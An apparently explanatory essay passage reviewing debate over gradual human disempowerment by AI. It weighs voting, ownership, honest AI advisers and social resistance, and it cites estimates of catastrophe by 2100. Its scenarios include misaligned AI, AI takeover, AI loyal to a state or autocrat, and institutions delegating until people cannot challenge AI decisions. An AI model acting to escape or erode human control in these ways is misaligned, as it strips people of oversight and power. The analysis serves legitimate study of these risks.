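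### Can people keep control of an economy that doesn't need them?

Pensioners are a good reason to think people can keep political influence through voting even without jobs. Most do no paid work, and they cost governments a great deal, but in most rich democracies they are among the groups politicians are most afraid to offend. Still, pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, there would be no such group paying the taxes and hoping for the same treatment later.

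Ownership could also protect people. Davidson thinks people could have AI systems invest for them, much as investors today rely on fund managers, and so stay rich as the economy grew. On this view, the plan would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned. Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another defender of the paper added that people who lose their savings today can still earn a wage, but could starve if they had no wage to fall back on. The same defender noted that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has since gone public, which answers part of that complaint, but people with no savings still cannot buy its shares.

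Kulveit's favourite example of formal control without real control is the British monarchy. The tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Humans could likewise remain the nominal owners of an economy they no longer direct. Duvenaud similarly cites the English aristocracy, which owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth.

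One critic objected that kings lost their power through violence and the fear of it, not gradually or quietly. Parliament's army defeated Charles I and Parliament's court had him beheaded, and James II fled from an invasion. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. If so, the monarchy is a better analogy for a violent AI takeover than for a slow drift. The objection seems right about the seventeenth century, but the monarchy lost much of its remaining power over the next two hundred years without a war at home. The British royal family is also still rich, despite losing that power. Duvenaud admits that he has no conclusive story for why people could not live indefinitely on a small share of a vast economy, and calls this one of the vaguer parts of the argument.

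### Would honest AI advisers prevent the drift?

Davidson's deeper disagreement is about alignment. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, people can ask them whether a new arrangement will leave humans powerless, and change it if the answer is yes. Davidson thinks people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing many decisions to such systems might even be good, and refusing to could be a grave mistake. On this view, the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are really about misaligned AI or a few people using AI to seize power. Davidson guesses other versions are about a tenth as likely as those two dangers.

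Kulveit answered that the important question is whom the AI serves. Institutions, not ordinary citizens, will own most of the powerful systems. If a government's AI is loyal to the state as an organisation, the politicians in charge may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it is loyal to the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why the politicians would not foresee this and change the AI's instructions, since they would have a strong reason to.

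Good advice may also be of little use to people who cannot act on it together. Governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades, but emissions have continued to rise because each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone. Similarly, an honest AI could tell every government that competition was slowly disempowering its citizens, and each might still prefer that others slow down first. Unlike climate scientists, however, AI could help governments negotiate and check on each other.

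Davidson's argument seems strongest for countries where citizens can already remove their leaders and could insist on having their own capable AI advisers. It is weaker for autocracies, where an obedient AI would mostly obey the autocrat. It also assumes that developers solve alignment, and Duvenaud does not expect them to. He thinks people will most likely lose some of their influence gradually and then lose the rest to misaligned AI or a faster takeover. Overall, he puts the chance that much of what people value will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent.

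### Is there a mechanism?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe many ways one loss of control leads to another, but hardly any in which a loss provokes people to resist. Both also treat the world as fairly uniform, although the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently.

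In Jedlička's account, people form groups according to how AI affects them. Those whose livelihoods depend on the industry could become "AI-loyalists", and those who lose work or independence could organise against them. The workers at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Fear of future AI could even cause a political upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". This upheaval could halt AI development, but it could also lead to violence, or to a crackdown that leaves the industry stronger.

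Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have replied to Jedlička, but some of their earlier answers apply. Duvenaud expects resistance, including mass activism, but thinks it will lose. He has also described research on the problem as being at a "beta" stage. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment*, tries to supply the missing mechanism. Sahoo argues that institutions using advanced AI come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then lose the ability to do the work themselves, so they cannot effectively challenge the AI's decisions, which makes the loss permanent.

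Sahoo's chain is clear, but it is mostly a list of steps that might follow one another. As Sienicki and Sienicki insist, evidence for one step does not support the rest. There is some evidence that people lose skills they stop using. There is much less evidence that they then become unable to object. A patient, for example, can sue a hospital without knowing how to perform surgery. There is no direct evidence for the last step, permanence, and perhaps there could not be any until it was too late to change course.

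Jedlička is right that resistance has already started, and the local votes against data centres are a better example than anything in the 2025 paper. But resistance often fails. When the Luddites broke machines across the English Midlands and North in 1811 and 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to stop them, and the soldiers obeyed even though they were working people themselves.
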